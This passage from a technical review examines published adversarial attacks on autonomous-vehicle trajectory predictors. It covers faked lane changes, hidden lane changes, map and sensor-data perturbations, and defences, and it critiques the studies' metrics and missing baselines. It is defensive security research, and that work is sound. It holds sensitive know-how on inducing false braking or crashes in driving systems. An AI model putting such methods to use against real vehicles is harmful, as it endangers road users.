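where $r_t$ is an arrow of length 1 in the chosen direction. "Ahead" is the direction from the road user's true position to its next one, and left and right are perpendicular to that. The dot product keeps only the part of the error that lies along the arrow. An error to the left therefore counts as positive if the attacker wants the forecast to go left and negative if the attacker wants it to go right.

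Without an attack, Trajectron++ had an ADE of 1.31 m on the Apolloscape dataset, but its average leftward deviation was only 7 mm because its errors to the left and right largely cancelled out. When Zhang and colleagues maximized the leftward deviation, it rose to 4.14 m.

In the earlier example of the neighbouring car, a forecast that drifts towards the AV and one that drifts away both have an ADE of 1.75 m, but their deviations towards the AV are +1.75 m and −1.75 m. An attacker who maximizes ADE has no reason to prefer either forecast, while one who maximizes deviation towards the AV will choose the first, which creates a false conflict. Accounting for direction is therefore a first step towards a planning-aware objective.

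It is only a first step because the formula does not include the AV's position, speed or plan. If the neighbour moves 3 m towards the AV but is forecast to go straight, the deviation towards the AV is again about −1.75 m. This missed conflict gets the same score as the harmless forecast that drifts away. The attacker has to look at the scene and decide which direction would cause trouble.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed an average forecast deviation of 1.85 m, half the width of a lane, as a threshold for harm. They judged that above this threshold the last predicted position would probably be in a different lane, so the forecast would probably affect the AV's driving. They based the threshold on their case studies and did not test it over many drives.

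The threshold looks too high for sideways errors. If the error grows steadily over six steps, the final error is 1.7 times the average, so an average of 1.08 m is enough to put the centre of the predicted car on the lane line. The threshold looks too low for lengthwise errors, because a car at 15 m/s covers 1.85 m in about an eighth of a second.

### Large but uneven increases in error

Zhang and colleagues attacked three predictors. FQA uses only past positions, GRIP++ also uses headings, and Trajectron++ adds speed, acceleration and, where available, a map. They trained each one on two urban driving datasets, Apolloscape and nuScenes, and one highway dataset, NGSIM. Only nuScenes has maps that Trajectron++ can use, so they tested Trajectron++ on that dataset both with and without maps, for ten combinations in all. They drew 100 random scenarios from each dataset and ran a separate attack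 for each of the six error measures.

The average increases of 167% in ADE and 150% in FDE, mentioned earlier, come from attacks on a single forecast. Attacks on direction produced average deviations of 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m lengthwise, and 62.2% of attacks exceeded the 1.85 m threshold. The results varied greatly between pairings:

| Predictor | Dataset | ADE without attack | ADE under attack | Increase | Leftward deviation under attack |
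|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | Apolloscape | 2.37 m | 5.64 m | 138% | 2.10 m |
| FQA | NGSIM | 5.44 m | 7.05 m | 30% | 1.19 m |
| FQA | nuScenes | 5.28 m | 7.83 m | 48% | 1.18 m |
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 1.97 m | 7.14 m | 262% | 2.65 m |
| GRIP++ | NGSIM | 7.29 m | 9.24 m | 27% | 1.10 m |
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 5.46 m | 8.32 m | 52% | 1.53 m |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 1.31 m | 7.11 m | 443% | 4.14 m |
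| Trajectron++ | NGSIM | 2.31 m | 9.64 m | 317% | 4.39 m |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 5.31 m | 8.73 m | 64% | 2.10 m |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 2.69 m | 6.81 m | 153% | 2.12 m |

The increases in the table average just over 150%, slightly less than the reported 167%, and in half of the pairings ADE rose by less than two-thirds. The percentages depend heavily on the predictor's accuracy before the attack. Adding a map to Trajectron++ lowered its error both with and without an attack, but the percentage increase more than doubled. The map hardly changed the leftward deviation, so in this test it did not stop the attacker from pushing forecasts sideways.

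The 62.2% figure appears to combine sideways and lengthwise attacks, and a lengthwise deviation of 1.85 m may not matter much. Some forecasts would also exceed this threshold without an attack. On NGSIM, GRIP++'s normal forecasts placed vehicles an average of 5.30 m behind their true positions, but Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of those forecasts exceeded 1.85 m.

On Apolloscape and NGSIM, Trajectron++ was the most accurate predictor without an attack, but FQA had the smallest error under attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to the rest of the path have little effect. Trajectron++ uses more information, and an altered path corrupts much of it.

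The attack can work with only a small change to the path. When Zhang and colleagues limited the adversarial vehicle's deviation from its normal path to 0.2 m instead of 1 m, ADE on Apolloscape still rose by 86%, and 27% of attacks passed the threshold. Removing the other traffic from the scene made no clear difference, so the effect came from the adversarial vehicle's own path.

An attacker may not know which predictor the AV uses. Zhang and colleagues tested whether paths designed against one predictor also worked against others. Paths designed against FQA or GRIP++ caused only about 16% as much error on Trajectron++. Paths designed against Trajectron++ kept 65% of their effect on FQA and 40% on GRIP++. About nine in ten of the transferred paths still increased the error.

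### Keeping the forecast wrong for three seconds

These results come from attacks on one forecast, but an AV replans when the next forecast arrives. In Zhang and colleagues' three-second attack with the Apolloscape dataset, one path had to cause errors in six forecasts in a row.

Each forecast uses six past positions, and the attacker can choose all six freely to mislead a single forecast. But the histories of six consecutive forecasts overlap and together contain only 11 positions, fewer than two per forecast. The sixth position appears in all six histories, so changing it to push one forecast left may push another right.

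The sustained attack was much weaker. The average sideways deviation fell from 2.49 m to 0.95 m, and the share of attacks beyond 1.85 m fell from 53.6% to 22%. The increase in ADE fell proportionally less, from 239% to 142%, so ADE understates how much harder it is to sustain a large deviation in a chosen direction.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, point out that forecasts early in an attack still rely mostly on positions from before it began, which weakens its effect. They also doubt that an attacker could drive a precalculated path precisely enough on a real road. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting software drive the adversarial vehicle, but they did not try this with a real car.

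### Three attacks on an AV's driving

Zhang and colleagues examined three cases to see how false forecasts could affect driving. All three used GRIP++ and Apolloscape, and each attack lasted three seconds.

| Attack | Average deviation before | Average deviation under attack | Effect on the AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked lane change | 0.18 m | 1.27 m to the left | Needs to brake at 12 m/s² |
| Hidden lane change | 0.61 m to the right | 1.22 m to the right | Notices the lane change 2.5 s late |
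| Faked braking | 0.22 m to the rear | 2.99 m to the rear | Slows down, by an unstated amount |

In the faked lane change, the adversarial vehicle drives beside the AV and stays within 0.5 m of its own normal path. For roughly the first second, the predictor forecasts that the adversarial vehicle will cross into the AV's path. Apollo's planning code would try to stop the AV before the crossing point. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this would take a deceleration of 12 m/s², more than the software's limit for normal driving.

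At 15 m/s, braking this hard would stop the AV in 9.4 m. Most road tyres don't have enough grip for that, even on dry asphalt, so a real AV would brake as hard as it could and might still pass the supposed crossing point. It wouldn't hit the other car there, because that car is not changing lanes. The danger is that a driver behind, seeing no reason for the AV to stop, could run into it.

The deviation in this case averaged 1.27 m, well below the 1.85 m that Zhang and colleagues treat as likely to cause harm. An average this small can still put the predicted car in the AV's path. If the error grew steadily and averaged 1.27 m, the last predicted position would be 2.2 m to the side. With cars 1.7 m wide and lane centres 3.7 m apart, the predicted car would then overlap the AV's path by about 0.2 m. The average also covers all six forecasts, and those that crossed the AV's path may have deviated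 further.

In the hidden lane change, the adversarial vehicle moves into the AV's lane, but the forecasts show it going straight. This is a missed conflict, and its average deviation of 1.22 m is also below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues measured a 2.5-second delay, based on when the predicted path first crossed the AV's. At 15 m/s, the AV would travel 37.5 m in that time. A planner that also uses other cars' current positions might react sooner.

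In these three cases, the size of the deviation was a poor guide to the danger. The faked braking had by far the largest deviation, but its consequence was the least clear. The adversarial vehicle drives about 10 m ahead of the AV and varies its speed slightly, so the predictor forecasts that it will slow down. At one point the predicted path is half its original length. Zhang and colleagues say that the AV would decelerate and that the result could range from a small drop in speed to a collision, depending on the gap.

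### Defences and the braking they prevent

Zhang and colleagues also tested defences. They added random changes to half of the paths in the predictor's training data, and they smoothed paths by averaging each position with its two neighbours. On the Apolloscape dataset, using both methods during training reduced error under attack by 26% but increased error without an attack by 11%.

In the faked lane change, retraining reduced the deviation by only 28%, to 0.91 m, but halved the required deceleration to 6 m/s². At the same speed, this gives the AV twice the distance to stop. The forecast still crossed the AV's path, so the false conflict remained, but the required braking was now physically possible for a car.

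The defences did not help against the hidden lane change because the adversarial path was already smooth. Smoothing did work against the faked braking, which depended on fluctuations in speed.

A detector that looked for unusually variable acceleration caught 88% of adversarial paths, but it also flagged 27% of normal ones, so it is a poor basis for deciding when the AV should ignore a forecast.

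### From a calculation to a braking car

The 12 m/s² figure is derived from Apollo's planning rules rather than measured in a completed drive. Zhang and colleagues came closer to a full test by running an attack on Apollo 6.0 in LGSVL, a driving simulator. Apollo used its own predictor, a different type of neural network from GRIP++. The adversarial path made this predictor forecast a lane change that never happened, and the AV braked.

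This shows that a false forecast can pass through a complete driving system and make the AV brake, at least in simulation. However, Zhang and colleagues describe only one scenario and do not report how hard the AV braked or how often the attack worked. They also do not report a rear-end collision, so the claim that hard braking would lead to one is an inference.

*EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reported similar effects with a different attack and different software. The test vehicle ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, with a predictor called TNT, and faced simulated attack vehicles. On a straight road, the predictor forecast something like a U-turn and the AV made an emergency stop. On a curve, the attack left the AV stuck. Bai and colleagues tested four kinds of road, but they too give no braking figures or success rate for these drives.

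Neither study shows how often such an attack would cause harm. Zhang and colleagues selected three cases to illustrate what could happen. The 22% of sustained attacks that caused deviations of more than 1.85 m is not a harm rate, because it includes deviations in every direction, whether or not an AV was there to be affected. For example, a forecast that wrongly moves a car to the left has little effect on an AV to its right.

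Scoring only the most probable mode may also have inflated the error figures for Trajectron++. The driving cases don't have this problem because they use GRIP++, which outputs a single path.

The adversarial paths may also be unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues allowed lengthwise accelerations of up to 9.9 m/s² on Apolloscape, the source of all three driving cases, compared with 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes. The higher limit is about as hard as a car can brake. If the adversarial vehicle in the faked-braking case came close to that limit, the forecast that it would slow down was at least somewhat reasonable.

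*Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map Based Attacks* (2023) argues that carrying out the attack may be dangerous, which could deter attackers. This is plausible for the hidden lane change, in which the adversarial vehicle moves in front of an AV that has not yet reacted.

### Tests on newer predictors

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that small changes to a vehicle's path also mislead newer predictors, but the effect ranges from modest to severe. These tests mostly use newer attacks, so they don't directly replicate the 2022 experiment.

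In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) reran the original attack, though on Trajectron++. They used L-GAP, a set of left turns that 16 people made in a driving simulator. The attack raised the average displacement error (ADE) from 0.12 m to 3.07 m in forecasts only 1.2 seconds long. But the altered paths had an average acceleration of 49 m/s², about five times gravity.

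An attack that changed the vehicle's acceleration and steering within realistic limits raised ADE to 1.03 m. Schumann and colleagues then also required that the vehicle still be able to complete roughly its original manoeuvre. Suppose an attacker wants to turn left while appearing to go straight. If the altered approach makes the turn impossible, a forecast that the car will go straight is correct, and the AV has not been fooled. With this requirement, ADE reached only 0.25 m, about twice its normal value.

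Schumann and colleagues caution that L-GAP includes collisions with extreme accelerations. The original attack takes its physical limits from the dataset, so they were unusually loose here. The result shows that a large increase in ADE can come mostly from impossible motion, though it does not prove that the attack was equally unrealistic in 2022.

The same group, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), attacked a newer predictor, ADAPT from 2023, in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. They kept the motion realistic and allowed path changes of up to 1 m. ADAPT's ADE rose from 1.17 m to 2.95 m on L-GAP, but only from 0.54 m to 0.75 m on rounD, a dataset of German roundabouts. Trajectron++'s ADE on rounD rose from 0.12 m to 6.34 m. ADAPT was therefore less accurate than Trajectron++ on rounD without an attack, but far more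 robust to one.

Schumann and colleagues also tested a defence that averages the forecasts for 20 randomly altered copies of the path. With the best settings, it cut ADAPT's error under attack on L-GAP from 2.95 m to 1.43 m and left its error without an attack almost unchanged. This compares well with the 2022 defences, but they do not describe testing it against an attacker who knows about the averaging and adapts to it.

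Predictors built on language models are vulnerable too. Bai and colleagues used their own attack to raise the ADE of one, Traj-LLM, from 1.88 m to 3.11 m. They also ran the 2022 attack against two older predictors, VectorNet and TNT, but did not publish those predictors' normal errors, so the size of the increase is unknown. In the VectorNet test, 62% of the attack's paths broke physical limits.

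*STEP* (2025), a benchmark of prediction models, found that large models were especially vulnerable, even to attacks designed against a different model. An attacker may therefore not need to know exactly which predictor an AV uses. In 2022 tests, however, attacks designed against another predictor lost most of their strength when used on Trajectron++.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) again targeted GRIP++ and Trajectron++, using only yes-or-no answers about whether a forecast had shifted far enough. The attack multiplied ADE by 1.9 to 4.2. A faked manoeuvre counted as a success if the average forecast shifted by at least 2 m sideways or 3 m lengthwise. On nuScenes, the attack succeeded in 78% of cases against Trajectron++ without a map but only 41% with one, so maps may offer more protection than the 2022 results suggest. Li and colleagues argue that the false turns would trigger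 emergency braking, but they did not connect the predictors to a planner.

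## Collision counts with a planner attached

In the AdvDO study, Cao and colleagues fed attacked forecasts to two planners in simulation and counted how often the AV crashed or left the road. It did both, but the experiment lacks the controls to tell how many of these failures the attack caused.

### What the attack maximizes

AdvDO assumes an attacker who knows the predictor's internals and the past and future paths of everyone in the scene. Because positions in nuScenes are half a second apart, the method first searches for accelerations and curvatures that take a simple model of a car through them within realistic limits. It then adjusts these controls, $u$, to mislead the predictor:

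$$\max_u\; l_{\text{obj}}-\alpha\, l_{\text{col}}-\beta\, l_{\text{bh}}-\gamma\, l_{\text{dyn}} .$$

The paper prints plus signs throughout, but the attack only makes sense if the first term grows while the other three stay small. The terms are:

- $l_{\text{obj}}$, the attack goal, which is simply ADE.
- $l_{\text{col}}$, the average of $1/(d_i+1)$ over the other road users, where $d_i$ is the distance to road user $i$. It discourages the adversarial vehicle from driving into anyone.
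- $l_{\text{bh}}=d/\epsilon-\sigma(d/\epsilon)+0.5$, which penalizes a deviation $d$ from the normal path. Here $\epsilon$ is 1 m and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.
- $l_{\text{dyn}}$, a similar penalty on heading, speed, acceleration and curvature.

Cao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3 and $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the limit on deviation soft. Straying 1 m incurs a penalty of $0.1\times0.77\approx0.08$ and straying 2 m about 0.16, so a 2 m deviation would benefit the attack if it raised ADE by as little as 0.2 m. Only acceleration and curvature have hard limits. Even so, the paths seem to have stayed close to normal. Their average Fréchet distance from the original path, a measure of the largest gap between two curves, was 0.14 (presumably metres), compared with 0.25 for the 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues. Five licensed drivers reviewed 50 of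 the paths and judged that about two broke traffic rules.

No term refers to the AV's plan, so any collision in the planner tests is a by-product of a larger forecasting error.

To mislead a planner that keeps replanning, AdvDO adds up the same objective over consecutive forecasts:

$$\max_u\sum_{t=-L_p}^{0}L_{\text{adv}}(t),$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}(t)$ is the single-forecast objective at time $t$. Cao and colleagues used $L_p=6$ in the planner tests, which lengthens the adversarial path from four positions to ten. One path must now serve every forecast, the same constraint that weakened Zhang and colleagues' three-second attack.

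One version of AdvDO fixes the vehicle's state at the start of the path, and the other fixes its current position and motion. For AgentFormer with a map, ADE reached 3.39 m with the start fixed but only 2.23 m with the current state fixed, so much of the attack's strength comes from changing the car's position and motion at the moment of the forecast. Some of the resulting error may not be the predictor's mistake, because forecasts are still scored against the recorded future, which a car with a different position and speed might not follow. The closed-loop planner tests could not use the second version, because every position becomes the current one in turn over several forecasts.

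### Plain and planning-informed error under attack

Cao and colleagues also computed Ivanovic and Pavone's planning-informed scores, which give more weight to errors that the AV's planning cost is sensitive to. The table compares the two kinds of score for the stronger version of the attack.

| Predictor | ADE | Increase | Planning-informed ADE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 → 3.39 | 85% | 1.38 → 2.05 | 49% |
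| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 → 3.81 | 73% | 1.46 → 2.24 | 53% |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 → 3.20 | 70% | 1.42 → 2.11 | 49% |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 → 3.58 | 70% | 1.76 → 2.46 | 40% |

The planning-informed scores are lower than the plain ones even without an attack. The weights in Ivanovic and Pavone's numerical example are never below 1, so they could not lower the scores. Cao and colleagues must therefore have used a different weighting, and only the percentage increases are comparable.

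The planning-informed score rose less in all four cases, probably because an attack on plain ADE gains as much from errors that are irrelevant to planning as from relevant ones, so much of the extra error fell where it hardly affects the planning cost. The forecasts may still have been just as dangerous, since a slope-based score can fail to reflect missed conflicts.

The planning-informed score added nothing to the ranking of attacks. Cao and colleagues compared both versions of AdvDO with two versions of Zhang and colleagues' attack, the original and one with corrected limits. Plain and planning-informed ADE ranked the attacks in the same order for every predictor, apart from ties.

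Most of the error was also in the adversarial vehicle's own forecast. For AgentFormer, ADE under attack was 8.12 m for that forecast and 2.03 m for everyone else's, not far above the normal average of 1.83 m. Trajectron++ showed the same pattern, with 8.75 m and 1.98 m. Cao and colleagues open their paper with an example in which the adversarial vehicle corrupts the forecast for a third car. Based on these figures, such indirect effects seem possible but usually small.

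### Two planners, with and without replanning

One of the two planners is rule-based and comes from Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. It works through these steps:

1. Extract from the map the lane centre lines that each vehicle might follow.
2. Forecast the other vehicles' motion along those lines.
3. Generate candidate trajectories for the AV and estimate each one's probability of collision.
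4. Among the candidates below a set probability, choose the one that covers the most distance. If there are none, choose the least risky.
5. Repeat after a fixed interval.

In this original form, the forecasts in step 2 come from the map, not a neural network. Cao and colleagues must have replaced them with learned forecasts for the attack to have any effect, but they do not describe the change or say which predictor they used.

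The other planner samples paths from a lattice, a grid of possible positions that bends with the road, and then applies model predictive control (MPC). Unlike the rule-based planner, it can leave the centre of its lane.

The AV followed a single six-second plan in the open-loop runs and replanned every half second in the closed-loop runs, with replayed traffic in both.

| Outcome under attack, out of 150 scenes | Rule-based, open loop | Rule-based, closed loop | MPC, open loop | MPC, closed loop |
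|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 26 (17%) | 12 (8%) | 10 (7%) | 7 (5%) |
| Off-road driving | none possible | none possible | 43 (29%) | 23 (15%) |

The rule-based planner never leaves the lane centre, which keeps it on the road but means it can respond to a threat only by changing speed. Cao and colleagues observed that it could not dodge head-on collisions. Rempe and colleagues had already found this weakness with an attack that makes other cars drive dangerously instead of misleading a predictor. In most of their head-on scenarios, the planner crashed whatever its settings.

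The MPC planner can steer around other cars, so it may leave the road to avoid a conflict that was falsely predicted. It looks safer than the rule-based planner when only collisions are counted. If leaving the drivable area also counts as a failure, the MPC planner failed in at least 43 open-loop scenes, compared with 26 for the rule-based planner, and in at least 23 closed-loop scenes, compared with 12. It is unknown how severe the off-road cases were, because a wheel over the edge of the mapped road and a drive into a wall would both count.

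Some of the differences are small and could easily be due to chance. These include the MPC planner's drop from 10 collisions to 7 and the gap of five collisions between the two planners in closed loop.

### How many collisions would have happened anyway

The table has no column for the same drives without an attack. This is the study's most serious gap, because planners also crash in simulation when nobody attacks them.

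Rempe and colleagues provide a partial substitute. Their rule-based planner collided in 1.2% of the unmodified nuScenes scenes that they later turned into attacks, and in 4.6% of another set of ordinary scenes. At those rates, 150 scenes would produce between two and seven collisions, so the attack would account for roughly five to ten of the 12 closed-loop collisions. This estimate is rough at best, because their planner used its own forecasts and replanned five times a second instead of twice.

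The collision rate without an attack can also be much higher. In *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025), a planner using the IDM car-following rule drove through recorded scenes. It caused a collision in 1.34% of them and was in a collision that was not its fault in another 8.98%. At that combined rate, 150 scenes would produce about 15 collisions, more than either of Cao and colleagues' planners had under attack in closed loop. A count of 7 or 12 collisions therefore means little without a baseline from the same planner in the same scenes with no attack. The comparison doesn't show that AdvDO had no effect, because the planners and scenes differ between the two studies.

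The open-loop counts probably include even more collisions that the attack did not cause. AgentFormer's forecasts, made with a map, were off by 3.81 m on average after six seconds even without an attack. An AV that follows a plan based on such forecasts for the full six seconds, without updating it, will sometimes hit something.

Off-road counts have the same problem. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models that reason in language, found that one model, Alpamayo1.5, often left the road without an attack. This made the attack's effect on off-road driving hard to measure, and some attacks appeared to remove a failure by pushing the car off an already unstable path. In many of AdvDO's 43 and 23 off-road cases, the MPC planner might also have left the road without an attack.

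It is also unclear how Cao and colleagues chose the scenes. They say they selected a subset of the nuScenes validation scenes, but give every count out of 150, which is the whole validation set. If they dropped scenes in which the attack was unlikely to work, the reported rates would be higher than the attack would achieve in ordinary traffic.

### Cars that cannot brake

In one case illustrated by Cao and colleagues, the false forecast makes the AV stop and the car behind hits it. That car could not brake because it was replaying its recorded motion. The study does not break down its collisions by type, so readers cannot exclude rear-end crashes from the count.

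*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this matters by running one learned planner, without any attack, both in replayed traffic and in traffic that a neural network controlled.

| Outcome | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Front collisions | 2 | 2 |
| Side collisions | 4 | 9 |
| Rear collisions | 60 | 2 |
| AV too passive | 32 | 124 |

Nearly all the rear collisions disappeared in reactive traffic. Some had occurred only because the AV drove slightly slower than the human in the recording. Others had a real cause, such as the AV failing to start at a green light, but now the car behind waited instead of hitting it. A false conflict that stops the AV would probably also cause a delay in reactive traffic rather than a collision.

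Side and head-on collisions can also depend on replay. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenarios in which the AV departs from its recorded path by turning elsewhere, shifting sideways, or changing speed. An average of 0.98 surrounding vehicles per scenario hit the AV and were at fault when traffic was replayed, compared with 0.14 with the best learned traffic models. Zhang, Peng and colleagues chose scenarios in which replay leads to a conflict that a reasonable driver could avoid, so 0.98 is not a typical rate. But an attack that makes the AV brake or swerve also takes it off its recorded path, and some of the resulting crashes will be avoidable in the same way.

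Reactive traffic is also an imperfect reference, because the simulated drivers still cause the remaining 0.14 collisions per scenario, which the researchers had judged avoidable.

### Replanning or a weaker attack

Collisions with the rule-based planner fell by more than half from the open-loop to the closed-loop runs, and off-road cases with the MPC planner fell by almost half. The closed-loop runs added replanning, but they also used a different version of the attack, which must mislead several forecasts with one path and is probably weaker at any given moment. Either change could have contributed to the drops.

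The attack may also lose strength in closed loop because Cao and colleagues computed the adversarial path from recorded motion. Once the AV brakes or swerves, the scene no longer matches the recording, and a predictor that accounts for interactions between road users may respond differently than the attacker calculated.

Two extra experiments, neither reported by Cao and colleagues, would help to separate these explanations. The first would have the AV make a single plan under the multi-forecast attack. If it still crashed in about 26 scenes, replanning would explain most of the drop to 12; if it crashed in about 12, the weaker attack would explain the drop. The second would run both settings without an attack to show how much of the drop replanning produces in ordinary driving.

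Closed-loop collision counts are a better guide to safety than open-loop ones. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes two driving networks, each retrained on scenes with a hostile vehicle. One set of training scenes gave one of the networks, DiffusionDrive, its lowest collision rate in an open-loop test with replayed hostile traffic. In a closed-loop test, however, its collision rate went from 37.5% before that training to 38.8% after it.

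### Retraining the predictor

A follow-up paper, *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), kept the MPC planner and changed the predictor. Its method, RobustTraj, uses adversarial training. Every training step attacks the current version of the predictor, then trains it to forecast correctly from the altered path.

Simple adversarial training worked poorly on predictors such as AgentFormer, which draw random numbers to generate several possible futures. This randomness obscures the gradient the attack needs, so the training examples it produces are too easy. RobustTraj replaces the random draw with its average value while computing the attack. It also trains on normal paths alongside the altered ones, penalizes large differences between the predictor's internal representations of a normal path and its altered copy, and adds realistic paths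 to the training data.

The table shows AgentFormer's results on nuScenes when the attacker can move each past position by up to 1 m. ADE is calculated from the best of five forecasts. The collisions come from closed-loop drives with replayed traffic, in which the attacker had to use one path to mislead a series of forecasts.

| Training | ADE without attack | ADE under attack | Collisions under attack |
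|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.86 m | 8.57 m | 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues' augmentation and smoothing | 2.13 m | 6.62 m | at least 1 |
| RobustTraj | 1.95 m | 2.86 m | 0 |

These results fill part of the gap that AdvDO left, because they are better evidence than its counts that forecasting errors cause harm. With the same planner, a different predictor prevented all ten collisions. That should not have happened if the collisions had come only from the planner's faults or from replayed cars that could not brake, so the forecasts must have contributed to at least most of them.

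Under attack, RobustTraj's error was still 54% higher than the normal predictor's error without an attack, yet it led to no collisions, so these results do not show that collisions rise steadily with ADE. Planners may well tolerate moderate errors and fail only when the predictor puts a false path in the vehicle's own lane or misses a real one there. The study counted collisions for only two predictors, which is too few to show when planners start to fail or whether the size of the error matters more than its direction.

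Cao and colleagues do not say how many scenes they tested for this comparison, and one passage describes the ten collisions as cases they "show". If they picked ten scenes because the car crashed there with the normal predictor, almost any other predictor would do better in them, and the car might crash with the robust one in scenes they left out. Still, such selection alone would not usually produce ten successes out of ten. Their introduction also claims a 100% reduction in serious accidents, including off-road driving, but they report no off-road counts for the drives.

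The attack behind the 8.57 m figure may also be physically impossible. It limits how far each position can move but not how the car accelerates. Shifting three successive positions, 0.5 s apart, by 1 m forward, back and forward changes the acceleration by $4/0.5^2=16$ m/s², more than ordinary tyres allow. When Cao and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' original attack, which has some limits on motion, the normally trained AgentFormer's ADE reached only 3.34 m, and RobustTraj reduced this to 2.21 m. They did not repeat the planner test with that attack, so it remains unknown how many crashes attacks with realistic motion would cause, or how many robust training would prevent.

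### Newer tests with better controls

Studies from 2026 include some of the missing controls, but mostly for other kinds of attack. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) comes closest to a matched test of a predictor. In its attack on AVs that share sensor data, a malicious participant sends altered data that shifts the perceived position of a nearby car by up to 0.5 m in each frame. The AV's tracking software accepts the shifted positions, and the predictor then forecasts a lane change that isn't happening. The attacker needs to know the perception model but not the predictor or the planner, and takes no physical risk.

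In closed-loop drives in the CARLA simulator, this attack caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads where the AV had driven normally without it. That baseline makes the result much easier to interpret than AdvDO's counts, because the attack must have caused the braking unless the simulator varies a lot between runs. A version that shifted an approaching car away from the AV's path raised the risk of a collision in 4 of 10 cases. These results measure braking and collision risk, not completed crashes, and a dozen roads are too few for a precise rate.

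*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds reactive traffic to a matched comparison. It runs each planner through the same difficult nuPlan scenes twice, changing only the model that controls the other vehicles. They all drive normally in one run, and up to two at a time behave adversarially in the other. If a planner fails to complete a scene, that scene scores zero instead of dropping out of the average. The adversarial vehicles in this study create real dangers for the planner and are not designed to mislead a predictor, but the same design would suit an attack like AdvDO. The adversarial vehicle would follow its altered path in one run and its normal path in the other, while the other vehicles reacted.

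Even then, comparing collision totals with and without an attack could mislead. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) examines false messages sent between connected vehicles and traces each collision to the messages the vehicles acted on. When several attacks ran together, the collision total was the same as without an attack, yet seven of the collisions involved vehicles that had acted on false messages. The attacks had also changed the traffic in ways that prevented other crashes. Totals from a planner test could hide harm in the same way if a false forecast caused a crash in one scene and prevented one in another by slowing the AV down.

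## Forced stops by cautious planners

An AV that stops for every predicted conflict will rarely hit the road user in the forecast. But if the conflict is false, the stop can cause a rear-end crash or block the road, and a collision count may include neither. An attacker can force such a stop by corrupting a forecast, as when a faked lane change made Apollo brake. Some planners are so cautious that an attacker can stop the AV without causing a false forecast, by leaving a few objects beside the road.

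### A forecast that leaves no way forward

Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, attacked the predictor Trajectron++ and passed its forecasts to a simple planner. They used one nuScenes scene, in which the AV follows a human-driven car at about 17.6 m/s (63 km/h). The planner picks the AV's next positions $s_t$ by solving

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\lVert s_{\text{goal}}-s_t\rVert^2$$

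subject to

$$\lVert \hat s_t-s_t\rVert>15,\qquad |(s_{t+1})_i-(s_t)_i|\le 16.5,\qquad s_t\in\mathcal Z_{\text{free}} .$$

The AV tries to get as close to its goal as it can at every step. It must stay more than 15 m from $\hat s_t$, the predicted position of the car ahead, and it must stay on the road, $\mathcal Z_{\text{free}}$. It can move at most 16.5 m per step along each coordinate $i$, which allows 23.3 m diagonally. (The paper gives no units for these limits, but nuScenes positions are in metres.)

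Normally, the car ahead is forecast to keep moving, so the forbidden circle around it moves forward and the AV follows. Under attack, the predicted positions bunch together and the circle stays roughly where it is. If the car ahead is forecast to stay 20 m in front, the AV can advance less than 5 m. The circle is 30 m across, too wide for the AV to jump over, and the edge of the road keeps the AV from going far enough around it.

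The attack raised ADE from 1.97 m to 26.52 m. That is close to the error from forecasting that a moving car stands still, which at 17.6 m/s would average 31 m over a three-second forecast. Gibson and colleagues list the planned positions, from which the distance travelled follows:

| Input to the predictor | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19 m | 42 m | 64 m | 87 m |
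| Altered map | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 16 m |
| Latest velocity set to zero | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |

With the altered map, the AV pauses and then moves off again in the fourth step of the plan. Only the false velocity keeps it stationary throughout.

No car could follow either of these plans. The planner limits how far the AV can move in a step but not how quickly it can slow down, so the plan goes from 17.6 m/s to a standstill instantly. Stopping from that speed at 8 m/s² would take 2.2 seconds and 19 m. The timing is also odd because the normal plan covers up to 22.6 m per step, which would be 45 m/s if the steps were half a second apart, as is usual with nuScenes. The result therefore can't be converted into a braking rate.

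Gibson and colleagues also did not execute the plan in a simulator. There was no car behind the AV, and the AV did not replan. Their warning about rear-end collisions is plausible, but they did not test it.

### How large the map change was

The altered input was Trajectron++'s map image. Gibson and colleagues changed it with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every value in the image by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the predictor's loss $J$:

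$$\tilde I=I+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_I J).$$

They give the range of the image values as 1 unit. For the forced stop, they set $\epsilon$ to 20 and did not clip the result, so every value could move by 20 times the full range. The resulting image is no longer valid, and a simple range check would reject it.

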